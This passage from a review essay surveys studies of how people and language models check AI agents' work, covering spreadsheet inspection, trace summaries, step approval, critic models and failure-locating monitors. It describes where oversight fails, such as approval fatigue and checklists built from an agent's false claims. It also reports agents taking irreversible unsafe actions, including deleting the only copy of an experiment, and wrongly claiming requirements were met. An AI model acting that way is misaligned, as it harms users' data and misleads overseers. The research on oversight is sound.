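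The model scored 92%, but it had a list of what to check and a reference solution to compare with the workbook. Inspectors ordinarily have no reference solution, so the score is weak evidence that a model would find the same errors without that help.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested models on natural errors outside spreadsheets, in tasks that people had written to evaluate data-analysis agents. In one task, the program that produced the official answer filtered out some of the data, although the instructions never mentioned a filter. Experts had identified 24 errors in these tasks. The best single model found 13 of them (54%), and five models together found 20 (83%).

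These rates happen to be almost the same as those for one person and for a team of three. They suggest that models, unlike checking programs, can find some natural errors when they can compare a calculation with its instructions. But another language model checked the findings against the experts' list, and the two rates don't count false alarms.

Seeded tests may still overstate how well models inspect agents' spreadsheets. Most of the faulty workbooks from Claude and GPT agents in *MBABench-2.0* (2026) came from misreading and poor judgement, which resemble the students' planning errors. The ten error types in *SpreadsheetBench 2* are mostly flaws within a finished workbook, such as wrong signs, broken references and double counting. Agents do make such mistakes, and one in *MBABench-2.0* recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. But a model could become very good at finding these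 flaws and still miss most of the faults in the strongest agents' work.

Seven agents got the same wrong share-capital figure, which suggests that even a model that checks the workbook against the original request may misread the request the same way the agent did.

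## Studies of people and models overseeing an agent's work

Most of the inspectors in the previous section had only a finished spreadsheet. Someone overseeing an agent can also read its *trace*, the displayed record of its steps, or correct each step before the agent takes the next. People usually feel that this helps them, but there is much weaker evidence that it helps them catch more errors.

### Checking a finished result

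Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten marketing and sales professionals who use data at work but don't program. The participants assessed eight analyses of sales data by the language model Llama 3.1, reading a description of each analysis's methods and results but not the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the method in their own words. They earned $8 each, and the three who did best earned another $6.

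The ten participants caught no flaw consistently, and each missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one analysis, the AI looked for the marketing plan that would maximise sales, but considered only values within the range the company had already tried. No participant pointed out that this ruled out the obvious option of spending more than before. Like people who inspect spreadsheets, the participants were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions.

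In a second survey, 18 other professionals saw analyses that the researchers had divided into clear steps. This helped substantially with only one flaw, in which an analysis meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine people noticed the pricing flaw, but on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

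A much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), gave 2,784 people a simpler task. They saw ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept or reject each figure. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others. This had no meaningful effect on how they judged the other seven, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. But checking three tables takes only a few minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether weeks of correct work would make people careless.

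Participants judged 66% to 68% of the seven figures correctly. Four of the seven were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

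Some participants also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Reviewers may do better if they know where to look. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from clinical trials and sends people the table cells on which two agents disagree. These were 15.6% of the cells and contained 40% of the errors. Checking them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while checking the same number of cells at random raised it to 93.0%. The larger gain is about what one would expect if reviewers corrected every error they saw, and Beck and colleagues' participants fell far short of that. The other 60% of errors were in cells where the agents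 agreed, so agreement was again a poor guarantee of accuracy.

### Reading the trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its ordinary trace, which lists every action with explanations and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

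The second study compared three summaries of the trace. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so this is weak evidence that the checklist helps more. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable even if one of its inputs is a guess.

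The third study added the checklist to the ordinary trace and linked each item to the relevant steps. With each display, every participant judged four finished answers, two of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
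| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |

The paper doesn't state the second row, but its other figures imply it. Accuracy improved by two judgements out of 48, entirely because participants no longer rejected correct answers. They missed as many errors as before and were more confident when they missed them.

The overall rise in confidence could be due to chance, and the rise for wrongly accepted answers is only just distinguishable from zero. A plausible reason for the rise is that the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Among people who found an error, the checklist cut the time taken from 271 seconds to 230.

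### Correcting each step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) that people should take part in an agent's work instead of reviewing it afterwards. They first had eight people try a prototype that paused after each step of a restocking calculation. The participants liked being able to correct individual steps, but five hesitated to do so because they couldn't predict what else would change.

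The researchers then built Pista, an Excel add-in that pauses whenever its agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If the user's correction affects later steps, Pista regenerates all of those steps and keeps the old version for comparison. Agents and people often neglect to update later steps when they repair a mistake. Pista does this for them, but the new steps can contain new mistakes.

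Sixteen graduate students and finance professionals each completed one task with Pista and one with the same agent stripped of these features.

| Average per session | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts written | 3.18 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 13 | 28 |

Each task had five requirements, so Pista users met about 0.15 more of them on average. Pista itself pointed out some of the detected problems. Participants found Pista more helpful and gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part while the agent worked exposed errors that a later review would have missed. Some participants described such cases, but the finished spreadsheets were hardly better. The study tested all of Pista's features together, so the effect of the pauses alone is unknown.

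The paper also gives no completion times, so it doesn't show how much time Pista takes to use. Shorter prompts save typing, but reading every step takes time. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which could cancel out some of the benefit.

The time spent on approvals would be a more serious problem in longer work. At 20 seconds each, approving 200 steps would take over an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes *approval fatigue*, in which users who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both consider approval fatigue a core weakness of approving individual actions.

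*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on manipulative websites. Eight participants who watched the agent live described switching between its written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Supervision still helped, because participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, even if they hadn't identified the manipulation.

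### Models that read whole runs

A language model can read hundreds of steps of an agent's work and may still miss the mistake. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, command-line work and bioinformatics. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then asked six leading models to find that first mistake in 1,423 of the runs.

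The last two rows of the table use the *F1 score*, which combines the share of failed runs that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| | Software | Command line | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run | 28 steps | 33 steps | 10 steps |
| Exact first mistake found (weakest to best model) | 7% to 27% | 23% to 32% | 37% to 63% |
| Within three steps of it (best model) | 49% | 54% | 84% |
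| F1 for detecting failed runs (best model) | 70% | 88% | 80% |
| F1 for calling every run a failure | 68% | 86% | 54% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models detect failure much more easily than they locate it. But a high F1 score can be very weak evidence that a model detects failure. The last row shows the score for a rule that marks every run as failed, calculated from the number of failed runs in each set. In the two sets with longer runs, the best model scored barely higher than this rule.

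The models also made opposite kinds of error. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but 39% of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the failures, catching only 32%. Newer models may do better. Even an approximate location for a mistake is useful, because a person might then have to read seven steps instead of 30.

The researchers also trained a small model, Scout, on the human annotations. It located first mistakes better than the much larger models, perhaps partly because it had learned the annotators' conventions. In a more practical test, the researchers used Scout to choose the best of an agent's several attempts at the same task. Scout's choices raised success on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On software tasks, they raised success from 75.6% to 78.0%.

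The same runs show why a reviewer may need to see more than the result. In 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct by itself. The researchers also found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that counted as solved. Three-quarters of the 65 were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the finished project would still have passed a check.

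### Does a reviewer with the same information help?

A reviewer who relies on the worker's notes can inherit the worker's mistakes. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether a reviewer adds much without new information. They compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. Some designs asked the agent to check itself, while others used a separate *critic*, a model that started with a fresh context. The critic received the task and could inspect the agent's files and run its own tests, but only the agent could make changes.

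| Who checked the work | Change in success, command-line tasks | Change in success, software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 points | −0.3 to +3.6 points |
| The agent, when it tried to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 points | −0.5 to +6.2 points |
| A critic that saw the task and the changes | +5.9 to +6.9 points | +5.1 to +6.6 points |
| A critic that also saw the trajectory | +8.4 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.1 points |

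Critics added at most 25% to the cost, while some self-checks at the end added more than 50%. Seeing the full trajectory helped critics on command-line tasks, but not consistently on software tasks. On visual tasks, they did better without it.

The critic used only sources that the agent could also use, but it created new evidence. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log entries, tested it and said the work was finished. The critic tried an entry with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent then fixed the pattern. The same critic model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed all seven agents, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a fresh start and how much from a second model.

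*VADE* (2026) comes closer to separating them, because the same model wrote and checked the analyses. Normally, a second worker in the system derives the answer from the evidence without seeing the first analysis. The researchers replaced this worker with an inspector given both the evidence and the analysis, followed by a second inspector also given the first one's report. The inspectors found most of the numerical errors, but missed 16 of 28 cases in which the evidence supported another reasonable answer and 7 of 12 in which the conclusion went beyond the evidence. The comparison favours independent work because it includes only defects that independent work had already found. It still suggests that a reviewer who has seen one plausible answer may not think of another.

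A reviewer with the same sources can help by running new tests or working out the answer separately, but can't make up for a missing source by being more careful. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and had a model write a conversation in which the designers had agreed what to build. A model reviewing only the document found 62.4% of the decisions that the document left out. The same model found 94.8% when it also had the conversation. For defects that were visible in the document, the rates were almost equal, at 88.4% and 87.5%.

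Adding review stages didn't make up for the missing conversation. A five-stage review of the document alone took five times as long as a single review and found slightly fewer defects.

The reviewer also has to use the sources. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked figures from companies' financial statements. It caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one line of a statement, and all of them with nine lookups.

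Reviewers that find more errors don't always improve the result. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own work detected the most errors but didn't improve their final accuracy. A cheaper reviewer from another model family produced the largest gain. The paper recommends choosing reviewers by how often their objections are correct, since a false objection can lead the agent to change correct work.

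### Review during the work or at the end

Unnecessary objections can do even more harm in the middle of a run. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context.

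Suppose an agent fails a share *p* of its tasks without intervention. If intervention rescues a share *r* of those failures and spoils a share *d* of the successes, the success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

In a pilot on ALFWorld's household tasks, a small model failed 89% of the time. Intervention turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures, which raised its overall success rate by 4.5 percentage points. With the same two rates, an agent that failed half its tasks would see its success rate fall by 22 points.

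Intervention improved results by 2.8 points in the full test on household tasks. On question-answering tasks, where the agents usually succeeded, no form of intervention helped. MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 64% to 38.5% even with the least harmful form. The critic predicted failure without explaining what was wrong, so more specific feedback might be less disruptive.

Vasudev and colleagues suggest choosing among finished runs instead, as Scout does. This avoids disrupting good work, but it requires several copies of the environment, because an agent can't safely try a change five times on the same live database and then pick the best attempt.

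Studies of people have not settled whether early or late review works better. Only Sabouri and colleagues directly compared correcting steps with receiving a finished result, and they had 16 participants. Errors were also probably far more common in these studies than in ordinary work. More than half of the scored figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were half of the answers in the final trace study. People who rarely see errors may check less carefully.

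The tasks were also short. Pista's tasks were meant to take no more than 15 minutes, so a mistake had little time to spread, and a user who found it at the end could fix it easily. In the trace studies, nothing depended on the answers. If an agent leaves deleted customers in a table, a reviewer who catches it at that step only has to add a filter. After several hours, the same mistake may have reached a dozen reports and an email to the board. Early review should be most valuable in such cases, but by then the reviewer would also have had hundreds of steps to approve.
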